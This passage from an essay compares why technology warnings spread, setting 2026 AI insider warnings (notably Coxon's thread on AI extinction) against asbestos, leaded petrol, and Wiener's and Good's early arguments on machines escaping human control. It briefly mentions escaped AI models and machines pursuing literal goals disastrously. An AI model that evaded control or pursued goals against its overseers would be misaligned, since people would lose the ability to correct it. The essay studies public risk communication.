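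Lichtenberg preferred to explain the difference in reach by public anger at the data centers that AI requires. Three separate polling efforts found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to restrict them. In his view, Leike spoke before there was a backlash to build on, Sharma spoke just as it began, and Coxon spoke at the right time.

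Shumer's essay, which Lichtenberg does not discuss, is a problem for this account. It came out in the same week as Sharma's letter and got about 80 times as many views, so millions of people were ready to look at a warning about AI in February. Lichtenberg could answer that they were ready to hear about their jobs but not about extinction. Even so, the mood of the country cannot explain why one warning got so many more views than another in the same week.

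A third explanation is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. paddo argues that one person's resignation is only a claim until the company's own head of alignment science endorses it, which makes it a disclosure. The blog borrows the term "preference cascade" from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz to describe people voicing an opinion they had kept to themselves after hearing others express it. Coxon had written that executives were hiding their opinions in this way, choosing sensible phrasing for the press but admitting their fear in private.

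The comparison supports this only in part. Shumer needed no confirmation from anyone. And when Leike criticized OpenAI in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do. But Hubinger was agreeing that his employer's product might kill everyone, while Altman was agreeing that OpenAI should work harder on safety, which is an ordinary thing for an executive to say.

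The clearest difference between the two popular posts and the other two is how plainly they described what could happen to the reader. Shumer told readers they could lose their jobs, and Coxon told them they could die within four years. Sharma's letter left readers to work out the danger for themselves, and Leike described a problem inside a company. Plain wording was not enough by itself, because Geoffrey Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for an AI catastrophe since 2023 without causing a reaction on this scale. With only four posts, it is also easy to find a feature that fits by chance.

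Luck probably widened the gap. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done instead of relying on their own judgment. These cascades can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first. The experiments with unknown songs found the same thing, and suggest that if September 2026 were repeated, Coxon might get 10 million views, or 300 million. A difference in wording may explain why his thread did better than Sharma's letter, but not why it did 150 times better.

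### Was the alarm a form of advertising?

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people therefore took Hubinger's statement for calculated fear marketing, while others thought it was a terrible blunder. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, made the most careful version of the marketing argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Like earlier critics of the open letters, he thinks that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful enough to justify record valuations. He joked that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. He does not accuse Coxon of lying, but thinks that even a sincere warning can help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

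Coxon replied that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that he had no Anthropic shares. His reply is good evidence about his motives toward Anthropic, but weaker evidence about his motives toward OpenAI, whose shares he kept. It does not answer Serazio, whose argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

A better reply is that researchers were already reporting this concern four years before either company was ready to sell shares. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The warning also risked hurting the business it was supposedly promoting. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was promising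 a bill to pause AI development.

Even if fear raised the price of Anthropic's shares, the warning could still be true. The marketing objection is a reason to trust people less when they profit from being believed, and it applies most strongly to Shumer, who sold AI products and advised his readers to pay for AI tools.

### Missing proof and anecdotal evidence

Critics also complained that Coxon had revealed nothing. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and wanted specific instances of negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed no private information about what they did. Forlini, who quotes both critics, would have liked screenshots and emails.

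The criticism is partly fair, but it treats the thread as an exposé of misconduct, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He claimed instead that AI could kill everyone and that the people building it believe so. His colleagues could confirm the second claim from their own knowledge, and they did within a day. Their agreement is much weaker evidence for the first, since people who work together can share a mistake. Documents would not have settled the first claim either, because they cannot show what an unbuilt system will do. Forlini also thought the lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they would not feel obliged to bring proof.

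Critics called Shumer's evidence anecdotal. He had described his own experience with programming and predicted that other professions would follow. Programming is a favorable case for AI because a computer can run code and check at once whether it works, while no comparable test exists for legal advice. In his defense, Shumer knew his own job well, and his readers could try the same tools on their own work that afternoon, whereas Coxon's readers could not yet check a claim about 2030. But trying the tools would show them only what AI could do in February 2026, not how soon it would replace anyone.

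### Polls before and after the thread

Many Americans were worried about extinction from AI long before Coxon resigned. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. In October 2025, 53% of respondents to another YouGov survey said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

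The two polls taken before the thread presumably differ because the pollsters asked different people different questions, not because fear of extinction halved in eight months. Comparing either with polls taken after the thread is therefore risky. On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both numbers are higher than the earlier ones, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

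Quinnipiac did ask one question both before and after the thread. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A warning with well over 100 million views therefore seems to have had little effect on that expectation, though views on extinction may have changed separately. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, does report growing worry, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

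Concern about AI has become more politically divided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. There were three years of AI news between those surveys, so nobody can attribute the change to one thread. But the change is consistent with the chain experiments, in which messages became more or less alarming depending on what people already believed.

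Most of the support for slowing AI down also predates the thread. The day after Coxon resigned, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68% of them backed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, 63% were in favor. The firm must have done most or all of its interviewing before the thread could have had much effect.

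The thread may have changed how much people thought about AI more than what they believed about it. In the poll from May and June, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who expected extinction had other priorities. Repeating that question would test Coxon's influence better than asking whether people are worried. The public also prefers a milder remedy than his. When Quinnipiac offered four options for American AI companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted AI development to slow but not to stop.

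## Warnings that stayed obscure or were forgotten: asbestos, leaded petrol and early cautions about thinking machines

Even the least viewed of those four posts got about a million views in two days. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos in an annual government report in 1898, and more than sixty years passed before newspapers and television covered the subject seriously. New York's newspapers put warnings about leaded petrol on their front pages in 1924, but the public then forgot about them for some forty years. In the 1960s Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good described how people might lose control of intelligent machines, but their argument became widely known only in the twenty-first century.

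### Asbestos: a few lines in a long report

Asbestos is a mineral that does not burn and that people can spin and weave like cotton. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it, according to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*. Deane, one of Britain's first women inspectors, reported that a medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, "glass-like" particles. She wrote that the particles had proved harmful where they hung in the air in any quantity. She also anticipated that people would mistake a few thriving old workers for evidence that a trade was healthy, when the others had died. People made that mistake for decades. Only a comparison of death rates could prove the harm, and the inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to make one for a single factory.

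Gee and Greenberg write that the inspectors' reports circulated widely among policymakers and politicians, who ignored the warning. The historian Peter Bartrip thinks hindsight makes the warning seem more prominent than it was. In *Too little, too late?* (1998), he points out that asbestos took up less than six lines of the 536-page report for 1899. *Dangerous Trades*, an 891-page book on occupational health from 1902, mentioned asbestos once. As late as 1929, a chest specialist complained that he could find nothing about it in the standard works on lung disease. Robert Bemer's warnings about two-digit years failed even though his profession knew he was right, whereas most doctors had never heard that asbestos was dangerous.

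Officials missed some easy opportunities to find out more about the dangers of asbestos. In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said that he had started with nine or ten others, who had all died at about thirty. Nobody checked his account. Murray himself thought that factories now controlled the dust better, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. That same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. British inspectors investigated again in 1917, found no new evidence and did not publish the result. American and Canadian insurance companies had money at stake and were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, but they had no reason to campaign about the danger.

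Bartrip's defense of the inspectors is partly convincing. The British asbestos industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. The disease developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis. Workers who became ill left the factory, so inspectors never saw them. These facts explain why the evidence was weak, but not why nobody followed up Murray's story, which would have meant tracing about ten people.

Doctors began to pay attention in 1924, when a pathologist described in the *British Medical Journal* the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked for Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. Four years later, a case in a Glasgow hospital led the inspectors to order a survey of 363 workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those who had worked with asbestos for less than four years to 66% among those who had done so for at least twenty. The survey probably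 underestimated the disease, because it left out people who had already quit through ill health. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and did not protect the builders and insulation workers who used the product.

Studies of cancer then widened the group known to be at risk beyond asbestos workers. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that Rochdale workers with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps, and a few months of exposure seemed to be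 enough. A London study of 76 patients found that over half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

Sustained coverage began in 1964, according to Gee and Greenberg, soon after researchers showed that the families and neighbors of asbestos workers were also in danger. The Independent describes a 1974 series in the *Yorkshire Post* about a factory where more than 250 workers had died. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*, a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll called the program unscientific and emotional, but the government responded with tighter limits and a licensing system. The documentary gave viewers a person to care about, although Jefferson's case added little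 to what scientists already knew.

For most of its history, the warning about asbestos had no such person and no author with a lay audience. The long delay before illness made a vivid event unlikely. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40, so whenever evidence of harm arrived, manufacturers could answer that factories had since become cleaner. Asbestos was highly visible, but people admired it. According to the history podcast The Disappearing Spoon, asbestos made a product sound modern, and one comic-book villain, the Asbestos Lady, robbed banks in a fireproof suit.

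### Leaded petrol: front-page news, then silence

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which allowed more powerful cars. The company called the additive "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead, and put it on sale in February 1923. Scientists had already warned the government privately. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that they had given it "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*).

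The public learned of the danger of leaded petrol in October 1924, when workers who made the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and had to be restrained. Of 49 workers, 5 died and 35 became seriously ill. The refinery was across the harbor from New York, then the world's largest newspaper market. Standard Oil wouldn't name the chemical, which made the illness a mystery, and its chief chemist at the plant suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) counted 124 articles in seven New York newspapers over 15 months. Reporters discovered earlier deaths at two other plants, and New York City and other places banned leaded petrol.

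Leaded petrol posed two hazards that were easy to confuse. Concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill refinery workers within days, while exhaust from petrol containing the diluted form might slowly poison everyone. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, at first believed that cars would carry the concentrated form, and warned that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among passersby. He corrected himself within days, but maintained that the lead dust was a grave threat. He later predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

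Newspapers gave substantial space to the slow hazard of leaded petrol. In the liberal *New York World*, university scientists supplied 42% of the text and industry 26%. In the *New York Times* the shares were 17% and 36%. Kovarik found that the coverage was mostly factual, although industry historians had accused the press of hysteria. Those historians thought reporters had invented the term "loony gas", but it came from the workers.

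### The conference of 1925 and its committee

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, told the attendees that the lead additive was an "apparent gift of God" which would save petroleum. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group, replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 people it had killed.

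The dispute over leaded petrol was mainly about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted manufacturers to show that a new substance was harmless before selling it. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that any poisoning of the public would have shown up during 27 months of sales. But nobody had looked for it systematically, and 27 months is a short time in which to detect a poison that builds up slowly. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that people could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

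The conference did not consider substitutes, although the *World* reported that the original plans had included them. Midgley had said that spring that no other known material would do the job. But in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, and told the engineers that alcohol burned cleanly and did not knock (Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). The *Herald Tribune* had found an earlier paper by Midgley on the dangers of tetraethyl lead, but no newspaper looked up what he had published about alcohol.

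The meeting lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of eminent scientists, which Hamilton took for a victory. The committee had seven months to investigate and relied on a study of 252 people, 134 of whom drove vehicles that used leaded petrol or worked in places that handled it. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban at present, provided that the government regulated the product. It also warned that much wider use might be more dangerous and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for public money to continue it.

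The Public Health Service never did the research. Coverage had already dropped sharply after the conference, and only a few articles reported the committee's findings. By then the deaths were more than a year old, and the decision reporters had been waiting for had favoured the industry.

Needleman and Gee write that for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. Their main researcher was Robert Kehoe, a professor in Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that both groups had probably breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in their bodies, food and utensils. This showed that lead was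 widespread, but not that it was natural or safe.

Official statements about leaded petrol lost their qualifications over time. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticizing it, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. In the laboratory chains on triclosan, reassuring statements had disappeared faster than alarming ones. With leaded petrol, the reassurance outlasted the committee's worries, probably because a large company had an interest in repeating the reassurance and nobody had the job of repeating the worries.

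Clair Patterson, a geochemist, revived the warning about lead. He had been measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth and kept finding contamination from his surroundings. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966.

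By the 1970s hardly anyone remembered the first dispute over leaded petrol. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, none of the lawyers who went to court over leaded petrol in 1974 knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the law the first of its kind, although the newspaper had reported New York's ban sixty years earlier.

Henderson's warning was correct. As the United States phased out leaded petrol, the average level of lead in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996, and researchers now associate harm to the brain with levels of 5 or lower. *Lead in petrol* (1990) also reports that blood lead in American surveys closely followed the amount of lead in petrol. But the warning was only one reason for the phase-out. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants,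 and lead ruined the converters.

Experts warned about leaded petrol, a technology that everyone could see, and the deaths in New Jersey were a vivid event. But those deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead was dangerous to make, which companies could address with safer factories. Nobody could point to a pedestrian whom exhaust had poisoned. A public institution therefore needed to keep measuring the slow harm from exhaust, but a body that belonged to the industry took on the work.

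### How companies weakened the warnings, and how much that explains

Much of the evidence of what companies did comes from their own papers, released through lawsuits. Geoffrey Tweedale's history of the British asbestos industry, *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust*, draws on a company archive released in American litigation. Turner Brothers' directors asked Doll to do a study, then tried to suppress his cancer findings. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, on condition that the bureau kept the work out of the press. A later contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. The bureau avoided the word "lead" in its internal letters in case they leaked.

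Companies also recruited people who looked independent. Hayhurst wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol while he was a consultant to Ethyl. He also secretly passed the Workers' Health Bureau's criticisms to the government. In private he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using lead, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Scientists who disagreed could face retaliation. After Randolph Byers found behavior problems in children with lead poisoning in 1943, lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. Patterson lost research funding after his article.

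These documents show what companies attempted, but it is harder to show how far they kept warnings from the public. Doll's paper appeared despite the directors' opposition. Warnings about asbestos were obscure for a quarter of a century before there is much sign of a campaign to keep them so. Newspapers also drop subjects without pressure from companies, as they usually did with the risks of nanoparticles. Kovarik partly blames editors, who printed each side's claims but did not investigate whether leaded petrol had alternatives.

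The surviving archives are a biased sample too. Lawyers obtain a company's papers when its product has hurt people, so historians know less about campaigns that failed or companies that attacked a warning because it was wrong. Hansen and Tickner are suitably cautious in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* when they write that manufacturing doubt "appear[s] to be a deliberate strategy" for some industry groups. Their claim is about intentions and doesn't address how many people changed their minds.

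The case is strongest where a company controlled the research. If nobody independent is measuring a hazard, journalists have no new findings to report and the public has no reason to think about it. That fits the forty quiet years of leaded petrol well, but it fits asbestos less well, because independent doctors kept publishing. German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer and began compensating victims in 1943. Britain didn't compensate victims until about thirty years after Doll's paper, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Industry pressure may have contributed to the delay, but so did smoking, which made it hard to tell what had caused a particular cancer.

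### Wiener and Good on thinking machines

The early warnings about intelligent machines faded without any industry having to suppress them. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had a lay audience. In a passage from his autobiography quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology. According to a press report reproduced on the website Afflictor, he predicted that robot factories would take over routine production within 10 or 20 years.

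Wiener published his argument about control in a less public place, a four-page article in *Science* titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that a machine pursues the goal people give it, which may not be the goal they meant. A machine trained to win a war game by the rules might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including the nation's survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. He added that machines work much faster than people, so it may be too late to step in by the time anyone sees that the goal was wrong.

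Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out the intentions of the people who program it. That answers the fear that machines will rebel, but Wiener had warned of a machine that causes a disaster by following its instructions. Samuel's program also showed that a machine can find moves its programmer would not have thought of.

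In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a second argument in a specialist volume on computing. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

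The weak point is the assumption that improvements keep coming. If each new machine brought only half the gain of the one before, the total gain would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

or twice the first step, and progress would level off. Good's reasoning shows that an explosion could happen, but whether it would depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Good's paper was also barely a warning, and it gave reporters no alarmed scientist to write about. He raises the hazard in the proviso about docility, but he opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century.

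Both arguments remained in the specialist literature, where even interested readers could miss them. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, remarks on how closely some of Wiener's passages match the themes of the forum, whose members had discussed the risks of AI at length. No organization like the Future of Life Institute existed in the 1960s to repeat the arguments whenever computers improved.

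The biggest obstacle was probably how little the machines could do. In 1960 the best example of a computer outdoing its maker was a game of checkers, while many of the people who read the pause letter in 2023 had already talked to ChatGPT. A vivid story could not make up for the difference. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and millions of people watched its spaceship's computer kill most of the crew, but none of them had a computer that could hold a conversation.

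## Argument, author and moment: what the cases share and where they differ

Between Wiener's article in 1960 and the pause letter in 2023, the computers, the authors and the wording all changed, so those two texts alone cannot show which change brought the argument to a wide public. The table below therefore compares sixteen warnings, including *Silent Spring* and several that stayed obscure. Leaded petrol, gene splicing and Y2K each appear twice because their reach changed so much between periods.

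| Warning | Vivid | Simple cause | Date | Remedy | Author's standing | Cost to author | Celebrity | Recent event | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1898 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Factory inspector | None known | No | No | Officials |
| Leaded petrol, 1924–25 | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Ban | University scientists | None known | No | Refinery deaths | New York front pages |
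| Leaded petrol, 1926 | No | Yes | No | More research | Official committee | None known | No | No | A few articles |
| Thinking machines, 1960 | Partly | No | No | Vague | Eminent mathematician | None known | Minor | No | Specialists |
| Pesticides, 1962 | Yes | Yes | No | Less spraying | Science writer | Industry attacks | Carson herself | Fallout debate | Bestseller, television |
| Gene splicing, 1973 | No | No | No | A committee | Biologists | None known | No | New experiment | Scientists |
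| Gene splicing, 1976 | Yes | Yes | No | Stop a laboratory | Nobel laureate, mayor | None known | Minor | Planned laboratory | National news |
| Y2K, 1971–79 | No | Yes | Distant | Four-digit years | Veteran programmer | Derision | No | No | Programmers |
| Y2K, 1996–99 | Yes | Yes | Near | Repairs | Consultants, auditors | None known | No | Early failures | Almost everyone |
| Grey goo, 2000–04 | Yes | Yes | Loose | Moratorium | Engineers | None known | Prince Charles | A novel | Tabloids |
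| Nanoparticles, 2002–09 | No | No | No | Tests and limits | National academies | None known | Prince Charles | Animal studies | Quality papers |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Partly | No | No | Six-month pause | AI researchers | None known | Musk | GPT-4 | World news |
| AI extinction sentence, 2023 | Yes | None given | No | None | Scientists, executives | None known | Minor | ChatGPT | World news |
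| Sharma, February 2026 | No | No | No | Vague | Head of a safety team | His job | No | No | 1 million views |
| Shumer, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Soon | Learn AI, save money | Startup founder | None known | No | Better AI tools | 80 million views |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | By 2030 | Slower development | Researcher | Job and shares | No | Escaped AI models | 150 million views |

A warning counts as vivid if it gave people a scene they could picture, and as having a recent event if something new seemed to support it. Many entries are judgments, and another reader would change some of them. Nine of the sixteen warnings reached many laypeople at the time, if we include grey goo, which is debatable. All nine had a recent event, compared with two of the other seven. Whether the author or group lost something by giving the warning makes no visible difference, since this happened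 in two of the nine cases and two of the seven.

### Argument: sudden catastrophe and slow harm

Vividness matches wide reach in all fourteen rows of the table that have a plain yes or no. A feature assigned by coin toss would do that once in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tries, so coincidence is unlikely. Hindsight is a bigger worry, because anyone who knows that a warning became famous has already heard its best image many times and may judge it more vivid as a result. The match is less clear in texts written before the warnings became famous. Drexler's description of replicators consuming the biosphere had been in print for fourteen years when *Wired* brought it to a large audience, and the Murrays' alarming book of 1984 had little effect.

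Warnings about slow harms seem to spread less easily. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in American politics, points out that not every issue makes people think of a mushroom cloud or a window broken by a sonic boom. It gives the example of DDT, a pesticide that built up gradually in the environment and worried mainly nature lovers. Because the public cannot respond effectively to every important issue, the book recommends taking some of them to courts and administrative hearings, where a warning can lead to action without spreading widely.

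Yet DDT was also the subject of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, one of the most widely read warnings about technology. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), the sociologist Allan Mazur tried to explain the book's success. He notes that Carson was not the first to warn about pesticides and that his students found much of her book boring. But her opening chapter describes a prosperous town where animals and then people fall ill after a white powder has fallen "like snow" on the roofs and lawns. A guide to American magazines lists an average of seven articles a year on pesticides in the two years before the book and over 30 a year in the three years after it.

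Carson was not an exception, since other warnings about slow harm also received wide coverage. Mazur cites a survey by Edward Lawless of 45 public alarms over technology that the American press reported between the end of the Second World War and 1973. Of these, 27 concerned long-term exposure to traces of a chemical or radiation. Four of the 27 began in the first decade, five in the second and eighteen in the last eight years. The survey can't show how many warnings about slow poisons failed, because Lawless counted only alarms that had reached the press.

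A warning about a catastrophe that can be described in one sentence probably has an advantage, because people can repeat it in full. But a warning about a slow harm can spread as widely if someone finds a scene that represents the harm, as Carson did for pesticides. Nobody found one for nanoparticles.

The other features of the argument are not consistently linked to whether a warning spread. A simple causal story made Y2K easy to explain in 1998, but Bemer's story had been just as simple in 1971. The pause letter made world news even though it raised several loosely related worries and gave no single chain of cause and effect. A fixed date pushed company directors to deal with Y2K as it approached, yet neither Carson nor the critics in Cambridge gave a date. A bold remedy probably helped the biologists in 1974, but the sentence on extinction proposed none.

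Peter de Jager's two articles of 1993 allow a closer comparison of wording because the author, hazard and year were the same. Only the second, headlined "Doomsday 2000", drew much attention. This fits the idea that presentation matters, but it is only one case, and the second article may also have had a better place in the magazine or appeared in a quieter week.

### Author: fame, rank and speaking against one's own interest

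Rae Goodell, who later studied the press coverage of recombinant DNA, began by asking why reporters quote the same few scientists. Her book *The Visible Scientists* (1977) grew out of about five years of doctoral work. In August 1972 she asked a panel of 24 people, mostly science writers, to name the scientists most visible to the public. *Standing in the limelight* (AIP, 1975), an article in the American Institute of Physics's magazine, lists the 39 scientists they named. The ecologist Barry Commoner came first, with 19 mentions, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich second, with 14.

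After 95 interviews, Goodell described visible scientists as "knowledgeable, articulate, dramatic, persistent and sophisticated about press operations". Most had become known for their research before entering politics. They then took their own opinions directly to the public rather than speaking for a consensus of their colleagues.

Her list helps explain how the warning about recombinant DNA spread. George Wald had eight mentions and James Watson six, but Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who did much more to raise the alarm, were not among the 39 people on it. Singer's 1973 letter stayed in the scientific press, while Wald helped bring the subject to Cambridge's mayor in 1976. Noam Chomsky, who had three mentions, was still drawing coverage to an open letter on AI weapons in 2015.

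According to AIP, visible scientists also risked ostracism for leaving their laboratories, speaking outside their fields or bypassing the referees of technical journals. *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the 'Celebrity Scientist'* (Fahy, 2015) describes the best-known example. Sagan, an astronomer, reached half a billion viewers with his television series *Cosmos* and used his fame to warn that nuclear war could cause a dark, freezing "nuclear winter". Harvard refused him tenure and the National Academy of Sciences rejected him as a member, although he published about 500 papers. A scientist who expects such treatment has a reason to keep a warning within the profession, so some warnings may have stayed obscure even though the scientists behind them could have made them famous.

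Goodell chose people who were already visible, so she could not say how many dramatic and persistent scientists had tried and failed. In *The public perception of science*, a review of Goodell's book, Nichols (1977) also complained that the book explains little about why certain issues appeal to the public. He noticed that none of her seven main subjects worked in industry. The AI insiders of 2026 did, and Coxon became visible because of his warning, unlike Wald, who already had a public reputation.

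Two protest movements of the 1950s used nearly the same argument but had very different advocates. One opposed radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and the other opposed adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. According to Mazur, both objected that distant authorities were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones. Both also worried about cancer and about poisons becoming concentrated in the food chain.

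Scientists such as Linus Pauling, who had ten mentions on Goodell's list, led the big-city campaign against fallout and helped to change national policy. Opponents of fluoride were mostly local conservative activists. Commentators dismissed them as cranks, and psychologists wrote about their "anti-scientific attitude". Yet the opponents usually won town referendums on fluoride. Prestige seems to have mattered more for getting a respectful national hearing than for persuading voters. The comparison is imperfect because fallout came from weapons that people already dreaded, and an American test in 1954 had showered a Japanese fishing boat with it.

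Speaking against one's own interest gives a different kind of credibility. In a 1966 experiment described in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. The usual explanation, set out by Wood (1978) in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, is that listeners discount a position if they can attribute it to the speaker's background or a wish to please the audience. If they can't, they are more inclined to think that the facts led the speaker to it.

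In an earlier experiment, Alice Eagly, Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two suspicions listeners may have about a speaker. Students read a speech in which a candidate for mayor called for strict action against a polluting company. Some learned that he had worked for environmental interests, and they judged him sincere but one-sided. Others learned that his audience consisted of environmentalists and local businesspeople who depended on tourism, and they doubted his sincerity. Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive. The distinction applies to AI warnings too. One critic may think an AI researcher sincerely believes AI threatens human extinction after years among people who talk about it, while another may think the researcher is trying to raise a company's share price.

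The effect is not very reliable. Wood tested it again with 288 women students, who read an interview about restricting pornography on campus. Some knew that the speaker had earlier declared himself for or against unlimited free speech, and others knew nothing about him. Readers thought him less biased when his position on pornography surprised them. But their opinions moved only slightly more than when his position was predictable, and neither group differed significantly from readers who knew nothing about him. (One sentence in her results states this effect in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) The surprised readers also remembered fewer of his arguments, perhaps because he seemed fair and they felt less need to examine what he said.

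More recent experiments on climate change produced clearer results. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* describes one in which people read a statement denying climate change, then a correction randomly attributed to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. The correction worked best when attributed to Republicans, even among independents, according to The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). The researchers suggested that Republicans gain credibility because they could be taking a risk by making such a statement. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland's *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* reports an experiment with 1,850 respondents, which found that military leaders could also strengthen an appeal about climate change. Generals do not obviously take a risk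 by making such an appeal, so surprise may matter more than risk.

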